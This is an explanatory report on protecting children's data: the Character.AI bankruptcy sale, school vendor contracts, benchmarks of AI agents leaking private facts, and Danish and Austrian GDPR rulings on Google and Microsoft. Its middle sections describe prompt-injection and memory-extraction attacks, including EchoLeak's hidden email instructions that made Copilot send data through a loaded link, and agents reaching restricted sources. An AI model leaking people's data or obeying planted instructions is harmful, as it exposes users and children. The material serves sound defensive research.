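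In mid-November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for its platform and user accounts, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Delaware had registered Smirks and Pangs the day before. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. It later identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

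The coalition, by then 42 attorneys general, objected to the terms. Its main points appear in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026):

- The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that minors had registered.
- The chats came with users' profiles, internet addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged.
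- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.
- After the sale closed, the buyer could resell the data or move it to an affiliate without informing anyone.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer, saying that user information would move with the platform so that customers could keep their accounts. It added that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated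 data", would transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding those accounts is a real concession, and the states had pressed for it. It still leaves gaps:

- **False ages.** Some children give an older birthdate. If a third of Character.AI's young users had registered an adult age, as in Ofcom's British survey, and the company had not caught them, about another million minors' accounts would transfer as adults'.
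- **Children who have grown up.** A girl who confided in a chatbot at 15 in 2023 is now 18, so her account may count as an adult's. The states asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, whatever their age today.
- **Models.** The sale includes Character.AI's models, and the company has acknowledged that it trains on users' conversations.
- **Data left behind.** Character.AI did not announce whether it would delete the children's conversations that the buyer does not take.

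The states asked the judge to exclude from the sale any models that Character.AI had trained on sensitive categories of data, citing the FTC's orders to destroy models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are reliable, the judge could separate the affected models from the rest. A pause would leave less money for creditors, who may include injured users, because a bankrupt company loses value every week.

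### How bankruptcy law treats a promise of privacy

Toysmart, an online retailer of children's toys, failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The FTC sued, and Disney, Toysmart's majority owner, later paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The case led Congress to add a rule on selling personal data in bankruptcy to the US Bankruptcy Code in 2005.

Under that rule, a company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders may sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. Before the court can approve the sale, a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on the sale, must be appointed. The judge must also consider the circumstances of the sale and find that nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

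The fullest recent interpretation comes from *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, a June 2025 decision by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri on the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers. The judge counted only the privacy promises in the formal policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, though the ombudsman wanted to include everything the company had told customers over the years. The judge acknowledged that a company could weaken its policy just before filing, but he thought the harm would be limited because of his other main conclusion, that a permissive privacy policy does not exempt a bankrupt seller from state laws on transferring data.

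| Seller's formal privacy policy on the filing date | Is an ombudsman required? | Do other privacy laws still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Allows a transfer with the business | No, though the judge may want one | Yes |
| No policy | No, though the judge may want one | Yes |

The ruling is bad news for anyone relying on Character.AI's promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Earlier versions of 23andMe's policy made similar promises but also warned that data might pass to a buyer of the business, and the judge gave effect to that warning. Character.AI likewise argues that its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Delaware judge does not have to follow a Missouri court, but if he does, the states' better arguments are those based on the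 laws themselves.

The relevant law for children under 13 is COPPA, which requires parental consent. 23andMe's lawyers accepted that federal laws continue to apply in a bankruptcy sale. Teenagers depend on state laws, which vary. These laws also protect less than they appear to, because they restrict transfers. The Missouri judge noted that 23andMe could have reorganized under a new owner instead of selling its assets. The data would then have stayed in the same company, and the states' objections about transfer would not have applied.

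The judge approved the 23andMe sale largely because the buyer was a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder and agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data permanently, and accept limits on future sales. Smirks and Pangs' opening offer included none of these duties, and its later commitment to Character.AI's privacy standards appeared in a press announcement. The states would have trouble enforcing that commitment unless the sale contract or the court's order includes it.

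Ombudsmen can improve such terms but cannot block a sale. The 23andMe ombudsman recommended asking every customer for express consent, and the judge approved the sale anyway. In the Character.AI case, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and the states pressed for an ombudsman, and the watchdog appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November. She and the watchdog withdrew their objections to the opening bidder once Character.AI had named the bidder's backer, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That resolved who was buying but did not settle what the buyer may do with the chats.

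### What a district can arrange before its vendor fails

A school district is in a better position than a Character.AI user because it can negotiate before any child uses the product. If the reading tutor's vendor went bankrupt, its most valuable assets might be its software, its contracts and pupils' conversations with the tutor, and a trustee would have a duty to raise money for creditors.

The district's first protection is to own the data. A bankrupt company cannot sell more than it owned, so the contract should state from the start that pupils' data belongs to the district and that the vendor only holds it on the district's behalf. A clause that transfers the data to the district when the vendor goes bankrupt is much weaker, because the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt seller disregard many terms that take away its property because it is insolvent. State law may also help. New York bars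 school contractors from selling pupils' data, and California's student privacy law lets a school order deletion.

A legal right is of little use if nobody at the vendor can act on it, as AllHere's furloughs suggest. The district can depend less on the vendor's staff by keeping the encryption key for the transcripts and notes in its own cloud account. The vendor's software then needs the key whenever it reads a record. If the vendor fails, the district can withdraw the key, which makes every stored copy unreadable, including the backups. Text that the vendor has already decrypted and copied elsewhere would stay readable, so the contract should forbid such copies. The model provider's logs would also remain until they expire.

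Routine deletion helps most, because it works before anyone knows that the company is in trouble. Assume again that pupils hold 3,000 sessions a day:

| Vendor's practice | Transcripts in its possession when it fails |
|---|---|
| Deletes after 30 days (about 22 school days) | About 66,000 |
| Keeps everything for three school years of 180 days | 1,620,000 |

Families who buy a toy have no school district to negotiate for them. Their main protection is to delete the child's account before the company or its data is sold, and Character.AI has reminded its users that they can. Few people act on such reminders. After 23andMe's nationally publicized bankruptcy filing, about 1.9 million customers, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts. A court can protect customers who don't delete theirs by doing what the 23andMe ombudsman suggested as a fallback, letting the buyer hold the data but not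 use it until the customer agrees. For a young child's conversations, a parent would have to agree.

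## Tests of data leaks from AI agents, and of the defences

Deleting transcripts on time limits what a failed vendor can sell, but it doesn't stop an AI tutor from sending a child's secret to the wrong person during an ordinary lesson. Researchers have measured how often agents leak information this way. They fill an agent's email, calendar or documents with invented facts, give it a task, and check what it sent to whom.

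### Leaks with no attacker

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and an online shop. Each agent received an instruction and a document containing the facts it needed and a private fact it did not need. In one task, the agent had to comment on code after reading a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. A second model judged whether the private fact appeared in anything the agent typed.

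Agents built on three GPT-4 models leaked data in 25% to 46% of the tasks, and those built on Llama and Claude in 10% to 12%. All of them completed fewer than half of the tasks, so they had fewer chances to leak than a competent agent would. Long pieces of writing were the main problem. At least one model leaked on 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post. An AI tutor's summary for a teacher is similar to a forum post, so it may carry a similar risk.

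The researchers also asked the models directly whether they should share each fact, and concluded that such questions make agents look more careful than they are. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o mini scored 89% when asked and 54% when it acted. But the paper's comparison table seems to list task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and the two Llama models scored higher when they acted than when they were asked.

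An earlier benchmark, *PrivacyLens* (2024), tested whether models follow everyday norms about who should learn what. Each model performed only the last step of a task, after a GPT-4 agent had gathered the information. It found that neither larger models nor better prompts eliminated the leaks.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test much stronger agents on complete tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) contains 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars, notes and social media, with new messages arriving between tasks. Each private fact has a list of people allowed to know it, which the agents do not see. Six models given no privacy instruction leaked private facts on 10.5% to 31.9% of the tasks, and at least once in 47% to 87% of the sequences.

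The second range is higher because small risks add up. An agent with a 10.5% chance of leaking on each of six tasks has a 49% chance of leaking at least once. If the reading tutor leaked in only 1% of its weekly messages to a teacher, it would still have a 30% chance of leaking something about any given pupil over a 36-week school year. The teacher might not notice, because in these tests 86% to 92% of the leaks happened on tasks that the agents completed successfully.

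*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. The agents completed 94% to 99% of the tasks and leaked data in 32.5% to 94.4% of them. Claude Opus 5 leaked least in Anthropic's Claude Code, and leaked in 43.6% of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw. When the researchers ran each task five times, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of tasks, so one clean trial is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

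The agents protected facts that look sensitive much better than facts that are sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 85% of personal preferences. Of the privacy laws the researchers used, the agents broke FERPA, which protects education records, at the highest rate. These results are a bad sign for an AI tutor, which rarely handles card numbers but does handle reading difficulties, moods and family news.

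These rates overstate how often agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues reworded their instructions to encourage thoroughness, for example by asking for a source's exact wording, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked. Models also rank differently on different tests. With no privacy instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked least of the six models that Staab and colleagues tested, but it leaked most of the 12 agents in AgentCIScope. A vendor therefore cannot rely on a published table to pick a safe model and has to test its own tutor.

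### Other users' requests in shared memory

Some agents keep past users' requests in a shared store and copy those most similar to the current request into the context as examples. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attempt to extract these stored requests. The researchers posed as ordinary users of two GPT-4o agents, one that answered clinicians' questions about hospital records and one that shopped online. They knew only what each agent was for. Each store held 200 requests, and with 30 messages the researchers extracted 50 from the medical agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

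The researchers extracted 31 requests from the medical agent when its store held 50, and 59 when it held 500. From the store of 200, they extracted 50 requests when the agent chose examples by wording and 20 when it chose them by meaning.

The vendor of an AI tutor might build such a store to reuse explanations that worked for earlier pupils. It could avoid the risk by saving only what helped, without personal details about the child. The note "A rhyme helped with the silent k" is as useful an example as the full conversation, in which the pupil also mentioned her mother's illness.

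### Prompt injection

In the memory tests, the attackers talked to the agent directly. With prompt injection, they only need to plant text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file. The model receives this text in the same context as the developer's instructions and cannot reliably tell which to obey.

The best-known flaw of this kind in a widely used product is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the instructions could make it put internal data into a web address. The employee's application then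 loaded the address automatically, sending the data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

In EchoLeak, the data left through a link that the application loaded rather than a message the agent sent, so a tutor vendor that checks only outgoing emails would miss a similar leak. The tutor also reads outside text in every web page it opens, every file a pupil uploads and every reply a teacher sends.

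### Instructions to the model

The simplest protection is a sentence telling the model to respect people's privacy. Staab and colleagues tried this on three models. They also tested their own method, PrivacyFlow, which adds a planning step before the agent acts. One copy of the model lists each fact it plans to send, the recipient, and what the recipient could work out by combining that fact with what they already know. It then approves, trims or blocks the plan, or asks the user. A second copy carries out the approved plan.

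Each cell of the table gives the share of tasks with a leak, then the average score for completing the task.

| Model | No protection | Privacy instruction | Planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8%; 85% | 11.9%; 76% | 3.4%; 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5%; 97% | 13.7%; 97% | 5.0%; 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9%; 89% | 29.3%; 84% | 9.3%; 78% |

The instruction barely changed the leaks, and with Gemini they increased. In AgentDAM, by contrast, an instruction cut the share of tasks in which GPT-4o leaked data from 36% to 8.5%, while the share it completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. The AgentDAM instruction probably worked better because it named the categories of sensitive data that the researchers had used to create their secrets, and gave worked examples. Staab and colleagues' secrets were private only in relation to particular people, so no list of categories would have identified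 them. A vendor could reasonably expect an instruction to help with a fixed rule, such as "never include a pupil's address", but to help little with judging who should know what.

Planning worked better, cutting leaks by 53% to 80% across six models, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash it took about four times as long and used three times as much text. Most of that model's new failures were messages that left out something the recipient needed. Also, no software stops the second copy from departing from the plan.

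Letting the agent ask the user for permission is a poor fit for a tutor. GPT-5.4 asked on 89% of tasks, and the simulated user approved most requests. A ten-year-old would probably approve most of them too, and under COPPA she cannot consent to a disclosure. The tutor would have to ask a parent or the school and wait for an answer.

### Filters that remove personal data

A filter looks for names, addresses and similar details in a text and removes them before the text is passed on. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 200 transcripts of real mathematics tutoring sessions with schoolchildren, which came from two online tutoring companies and had first been marked up by hand. A good filter has to find most of the personal details and leave everything else alone. This is difficult in mathematics, because "Riemann" may be a pupil or the mathematician Riemann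 sums are named after.

| Filter | Personal details found | Removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard free tool from Microsoft | 82% and 91% | 15% and 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole transcript | 77% and 39% | 96% and 98% |
| Two-stage filter on the researchers' own computer | 98% and 98% | 93% and 95% |

Each cell gives one figure for each of the two companies. Gemini did worst on the company whose sessions were much longer. In the two-stage filter, small models mark anything that might be personal, then a larger model uses the surrounding conversation to decide whether each item is. This filter also keeps the transcripts on the school's or vendor's own machines, so no other company receives the children's words. *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026) reports similar accuracy for a related filter, but its test set is the same size and apparently contains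 the same 100 transcripts, so it adds little independent support.

Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, checked 1,000 sessions that a tutoring company had filtered with Presidio. The filter had missed 159 names, sometimes because of small differences in typing. In the researchers' simulated examples, it found "Olivia" but missed "olivia". Nearly two-thirds of the messages it had altered contained wrong removals, such as digits from a division problem that it wrongly identified as a driver's license number. The company's data safety rules barred the researchers from seeing the original messages, so they used a model to infer what the filter had removed, and the counts are approximate.

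Removing too much text from pupils' messages can ruin a lesson. Guo and Li (2025), in *SRPG*, added invented personal details to 2,262 pupil messages from a mathematics tutoring dataset. A filter that masked every number and capitalized word stopped all leaks but cut the share of solvable problems from 71% to 1%. Their own method masks the text, then has a model write out the mathematics separately. It also stopped all leaks, but only 42% of the problems remained solvable. According to the abstract, the method reproduced the mathematics exactly in 83% of cases, but the results table gives 9% and lists the 83% under a different measure. The zero leak rates are less impressive than they look, because the attacks succeeded on only a third of the unprotected messages.

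These filters mostly find names. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, names made up 81% of the personal details at one company and 99% at the other. "My mom's in the hospital and I'm at my grandma's" contains no name, address or number, so a name filter would miss it. Filters that use a model to judge each fact in context have done badly so far. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried using a model to clean the document before the agent read it and, separately, using one to check the agent's output. They found neither approach satisfactory.

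A filter strong enough to remove family news could also remove signs of abuse, which children often reveal in passing. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, sent six consumer chatbots five invented messages in which a child hinted at harm. None of the chatbots asked the open questions that guidance on interviewing children recommends. If the tutor's filter silently deleted a hint like these, no adult would see it. The vendor would need to decide which remarks the filter should send to a trained person at the school before deleting them.

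### Only the fields a task needs

A records tool that returns only the pupil's reading level, backed by the temporary keys described in the section on Illuminate, gives the same protection every time because it does not rely on a model's judgement.

Developers can extend the idea to tasks whose data needs vary. In a 2024 design called AirGapAgent, one model selects the data relevant to the task, and a second model, which sees only that data, deals with the outside world. Bagdasarian and colleagues, who designed it, tested it against an outsider who misled the agent about its situation. An ordinary agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the user's data without an attack but only 45% under attack, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under attack.

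*GapLeak* (2026) found that this approach can fail when the software around the agent does not enforce the limit. Researchers gave web agents less information than their tasks needed, while leaving more sensitive sources within reach. The agents searched those sources, and misleading text on a website then led them to disclose what they had found. Telling the agents to use only authorized information reduced the leaks only partly, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The tutor's vendor would therefore have to prevent the tutor from opening the full record. If a lesson needs a field that the tool does not return, the tutor should stop and tell the teacher.

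Free text is harder to limit than a database. A teacher's note might read "Reading at third-grade level; be gentle, her mother is ill", and a tool that returns the note returns the mother's illness along with the reading level. The district could reduce this problem by having teachers enter the reading level in its own field. *ITAS* (2026) describes a tutoring system whose teacher-facing agent receives pupils' data only after other software has replaced their names with codes, though its designers acknowledge that a pupil's questions and mistakes can still identify her.

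### Separate memory for each user

Giving each pupil a separate memory stops other pupils from extracting it with clever questions, the risk measured on the hospital and shopping agents. However, *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) points out that agents routinely copy remembered facts into the requests they send to tools. A malicious tool can exploit this to extract a user's memory piece by piece over several sessions, even though that memory never mixes with anyone else's. The vendor can limit this by having its own software build each request from a few permitted fields, as with the horse-story search.

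Separation by user also fails when several people share one conversation. Suppose the pupil tells the tutor about her mother in a private session and later joins a group lesson with two classmates. The software detects that she is present and loads the tutor's memory of her, and the tutor asks in front of everyone whether her mother is home yet.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching to each remembered fact the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software may put a fact *F* into the context only if

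V ⊆ Aud(*F*)

where V is the set of people present now and Aud(*F*) is the set who were present then. The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. In the private session the audience was the pupil alone. In the group lesson V contains the pupil and two classmates, who were not in that audience, so the fact stays out. In her next private session it comes back. If the software cannot tell who is present, it admits only public facts.

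Liu ran 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered the context in any of them. This result follows from the rule itself, so the runs mainly check that the program applies the rule correctly. Liu did not measure how well agents complete tasks under the rule, which will sometimes block too much. For example, if a teacher joined the tutor's next session, the software would withhold every private note, including the ones about silent letters. The rule also relies on the login. If a classmate picks up the pupil's tablet while the pupil is still logged in, the software will treat the classmate as the pupil.

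### Rules that ordinary code enforces

The methods above mostly control what the model receives. Another group controls where data may go after the model has read it. The software labels each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the agent works, and checks them before every tool call. Ordinary code does the checking, so planted text cannot override the checks.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads web pages and emails but cannot call tools, and only returns values for the program to use. An instruction planted in a web page therefore cannot add a step to the program. The software also records where each value came from and who may receive it. FIDES, by researchers at Microsoft, labels values for confidentiality, which limits who may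 see them, and for integrity, which marks whether they came from a trusted source.

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues also built. It has 97 tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, and 629 tests in which planted text is meant to divert the agent. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee against such diversion, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. That is a modest loss for a guarantee, although office tasks are a poor guide to how much a tutor's lessons would suffer. AgentDojo also focuses on attacks, so the result does not show that CaMeL prevents the ordinary oversharing that Staab and colleagues measured.

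Suppose the tutor has read the pupil's special-education plan and then opens a web page about horses. The page contains a planted instruction to email the plan to an address that nobody at the school knows.

| Data | Source | Who may receive it | Can it choose a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-education plan | District database | Her teacher | No |
| Teacher's address | District directory | The tutor's email tool | Yes |
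| Story about horses | Web page | Anyone | No |
| Transcript of the session | The pupil | Her teacher | No |

The software then lets a message go out only if every recipient is on the list for every item it contains and the address comes from a source that is allowed to choose recipients.

1. The model, following the planted text, requests an email to the unknown address with the plan attached.
2. The software finds that the address came from a web page, which may not choose a recipient.
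3. It also finds that the plan may go only to her teacher.
4. It refuses the call and alerts the vendor's staff.

Either rule would have stopped the message, even though the model followed all of the attacker's instructions. The vendor would also have to apply the same checks to links and images that the app loads, because EchoLeak used them.

Even without an attack, the tutor might write to the teacher, "She did well today, though her mother is in the hospital and she cried about it." The teacher is allowed to receive the transcript and the address is correct, so the software sends the message. The pupil may have told the tutor because she did not want her teacher to know. The vendor could prevent this by allowing fewer people to receive remarks about family, but a model would first have to recognize those remarks, and it would make the errors found in the filter tests. The rule also checks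 only the address, so the software cannot tell if a teaching assistant reads the same mailbox.

Strict labels can also block useful work. Anything a model writes after reading the plan might contain part of it, so strict labelling applies the plan's restrictions to that text too. The tutor could then not search for a story, because a search company is not allowed to receive the plan. The vendor can avoid this by never giving the tutor the plan, or by building the search query in ordinary code.

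Such rules suit schools better than most offices. In Staab and colleagues' tests, the agent had to guess from emails who might know about a relative's illness. A school district already keeps lists of each pupil's teachers and parents, and the tutor has only a handful of legitimate recipients. The district can list those recipients once and update the list when a pupil changes class.

### What tests on children are missing

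None of these tests gave an agent real children's records or had children use the agent. The agent benchmarks used invented adults and office work, and the shared-memory test used hospital questions and shopping requests. Only the filter tests used real children's transcripts, and in those tests software processed stored conversations with tutors, with no agent choosing what to send.

Benchmarks for child safety do not measure whether agents leak data. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories of harm in 17 classification systems and benchmarks, including several made for children. The privacy category in KORA, a benchmark developed with help from child-safety experts, covers models that encourage a child to reveal personal details or fail to discourage this, but not what an agent later does with those details. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes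 questions about online privacy, which people wrote for the benchmark without using children's private data.

There are good reasons not to test leaking agents on real children, but the lack of such tests limits what a school can conclude. A child types differently from an office worker, volunteers more and rarely checks what the agent has sent. She may also ask for the leak herself, for example by telling the tutor to send her story to a friend. These differences could make a tutor's leak rate higher than the published rates, although it could also be lower because a tutor has far fewer tools and recipients than an office assistant.

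### The privacy-by-design proposal

*A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) offers developers a way to build these protections in from the start. It draws seven principles from COPPA, the GDPR and Canada's federal privacy law: data minimization, purpose limitation, transparency, user rights, accountability, security and meaningful consent. It assigns controls to each principle at four stages: data collection, model training, operation and monitoring, and continuous validation. The worked example is an educational tutor for children under 13.

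Several of the framework's controls fit the evidence well. One is to tag each piece of data with the person it concerns and the purposes that person or their parent has agreed to, and have the software check the tags whenever anything uses the data. These tags are similar to the labels in CaMeL and FIDES, with purposes added. The framework also has the operator ask for consent again before collecting a new type of data, such as a child's voice.

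Other measures in the framework depend on techniques that have done less well. One is a filter that rewrites a child's message to remove sensitive or irrelevant details before the main system receives it. The paper acknowledges that a system may still capture such details and later use them in training, and that compliance may stay partial in some cases. Parents' dashboards and repeated consent requests are useful only if parents respond to them. The framework's four stages follow the life of a model, so a vendor would have to work out how they apply to tool calls, where many of an agent's leaks happen.

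The framework adopts an older principle that privacy and a product's other goals are compatible. The tests suggest a trade-off for general assistants, since planning, filters and CaMeL all reduce the number of tasks completed. A narrow product can come closer to the principle. For example, a tutor that receives only a child's reading level loses almost nothing by having no access to medical records.

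Addae and colleagues argue from law, published research and their worked example, and do not compare leak rates with and without their controls. The stage they call continuous validation would suit that comparison. A vendor could run complete lessons with fictional pupils, as in the deletion test, and search everything that leaves the system for the pupils' secrets.

A vendor that sees no leaks in *n* independent test sessions can be 95% confident that the true leak rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 30 leaks a day in a district with 3,000 sessions a day. The vendor would need about 9,000 clean sessions to bring that limit down to one leak a day. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the framework, because Guo and colleagues found that either change can alter the leak rate.

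## Google and Microsoft in Danish and Austrian schools: who answers for the data

Schools can rarely test what a vendor and its suppliers do with pupils' data, but under European law they are still expected to know. In disputes over classroom products from Google and Microsoft, regulators in Denmark and Austria have had to decide who is responsible when a school cannot find out.

The Danish and Austrian decisions rest on the GDPR's distinction between the controller, which makes the decisions about data, and the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. The controller must have a legal basis, inform people and answer their requests, and the processor must help with those answers. A contract can record these roles, but they depend on who actually makes the decisions. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, so one company can hold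 both roles in the same product.

### The Danish Chromebook case

In 2019 a father in the Danish municipality of Helsingør found his eight-year-old son's name and school on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids' data on school laptops* (2024). The schools used Chromebooks (laptops that run Google's software) and Google Workspace for Education (online programs for schoolwork).

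In July 2022 the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, banned the municipality of Helsingør from processing personal data with Google Workspace until it had documented and assessed the risks and complied with the GDPR (EDPB's *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace*). It suspended the ban in September. By late October it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to find out what Google did with the data and to correct their contracts.

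KL, the municipalities' association, worked with Google on the answer and sent it in June 2023 with 32 attachments. Google's role turned out to vary with the product and the type of data:

| Product | Content, such as pupils' documents | Data about how pupils use the product |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace for Education | Processor | Controller |
| Chrome Education Upgrade, for managing school laptops | Processor | Controller |
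| Chrome browser | Controller | Controller |
| ChromeOS, the laptops' operating system | Controller | Controller |

The municipalities had no contract with Google covering the browser or the operating system. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and these are an agreement between Google and the user, in this case the pupil and her parents.

Google used the data it controlled for two groups of purposes. The "original" purposes included delivering the service, keeping it secure and meeting legal duties. The "derived" purposes were maintaining and improving Google's products, measuring their performance and developing new features. Google said its engineers studied patterns across many users and had no interest in what any individual user did.

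KL argued that Danish school law calls for computers to be part of every subject, and that schools would end up with outdated tools if suppliers could not improve them. Under the two-step test it proposed, a municipality would first need authority to give Google the data required to deliver the service, and other uses would then count as Google's own further processing.

On 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet (2024) rejected this test. A municipality needs authority for every purpose it knows about when it hands over the data, and it knew about these purposes from Google's terms. The regulator accepted the original purposes because Google could not deliver the service without them. It rejected the derived purposes because they also improved products that Google sells to everyone, using data from children who had to use the laptops. Nothing in the school law showed that parliament had intended this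 use of the data.

Datatilsynet reached this conclusion even though it considered the use relatively unintrusive, since Google replaced pupils' identities with codes and combined the data into general patterns. It also accepted that Google did not use the data for marketing. Datatilsynet requires a clearer legal basis the more intrusive a use is, so a vendor that wants to improve its own products with pupils' conversations would find that use harder to justify.

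### What changed after the 2024 order

The municipalities had until 1 August 2024 to comply. They could stop sending the data for the derived purposes, persuade Google not to use it for them, or wait for parliament to pass a law allowing it. Industry representatives and public-sector suppliers warned of far-reaching, unintended effects on public IT in an open letter, *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* (2024) ("We must find a way forward from the Chromebook case"). KL asked the government for a legal basis.

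In June Google agreed to give up the derived purposes. Allan Frank, an IT security specialist at Datatilsynet, said the municipalities would also need a way to check that Google kept to the contract, according to *KL*, a report on the Danish local-government news site DK Nyt. Google agreed to this while dozens of municipalities risked losing their school laptops. A single district negotiating with a large supplier would probably have less influence.

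Datatilsynet accepted the agreement on 10 July 2024. In a letter to KL, it set out what it expects of any controller, as summarized in Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024), the justice minister's answer to a question in parliament:

- The municipality must know at all times what processing takes place and on what terms.
- No vague, unclear or secret terms may prevent it from assessing a processor.
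- It must be able to suspend or stop the processing if a change makes compliance impossible, or impossible to prove, and do so within the notice period the contract gives it.
- It must be able to explain to the people concerned how the processing happens, who does it and in what role.

The letter left open what happened to data at Google's subprocessors. On 29 January 2026 Datatilsynet issued "serious criticism" of 51 municipalities over subprocessors outside the EU, according to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*. The regulator warned that the municipalities would probably break the law if they did not use the restrictive settings KL had specified, or if they hired a processor whose subprocessors abroad could not offer protection equivalent to the EU's. It added that they could have avoided the problem by assessing the product before buying it.

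In a separate answer published the same day, Datatilsynet advised controllers to check their contracts for open-ended clauses about transfers abroad. A controller that leaves such a clause in place may be treated as having accepted the transfers, and in some cases could face criminal liability.

Datatilsynet directed its orders and criticism at the municipalities, although Google had designed the product and written the terms. Iceland's regulator likewise fined five municipalities a combined 12.8 million krónur over their schools' use of Google's services, according to IAPP's *Iceland DPA issues ISK12.8M in edtech fines*.

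### The Austrian access request

Switching from Google to Microsoft would not necessarily have solved the Danish schools' problem. Datatilsynet, Denmark's data protection authority, said in February 2024 that schools moving to Microsoft 365 would face a "corresponding issue" about passing data to the supplier (IAPP's *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024)).

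In Austria, a father asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about his daughter. Microsoft referred the request to her school, according to Digital Watch's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR*. The school could provide only minimal information because it had no access to the data Microsoft held, according to noyb, the privacy campaign group that represented the pupil. The education ministry could not explain the data either. In June 2024 noyb filed two complaints with the Austrian data protection authority, one about the request and one about tracking cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device to recognize it later.

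Microsoft told the authority that it was generally not the controller, but the authority disagreed in October 2025. According to noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, the authority ordered Microsoft, the school and the ministry to answer the request, and ordered the deletion of data from the tracking cookies. The authority found that the local education board was not a controller. Microsoft also had to explain what it meant by using data for "business modelling" and whether it had passed data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr.

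The authority decided the cookie complaint in January 2026. According to noyb (2026), Microsoft's documentation describes the cookies as analyzing users' behavior, collecting browser data and serving advertising. The school and the ministry said they had not known about the cookies, so they could not have told parents. The authority gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using them on the pupil's device. It also rejected Microsoft's argument that its Irish subsidiary was in charge, finding that the American parent company made the relevant decisions.

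Published summaries differ on who is legally responsible for the data in the Austrian Microsoft 365 case. CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students* describes Microsoft, the ministry and the school as jointly responsible, while LexisNexis (2025) calls Microsoft an independent controller. This matters to parents because they can take a request to any joint controller, whereas an independent controller answers only for its own processing.

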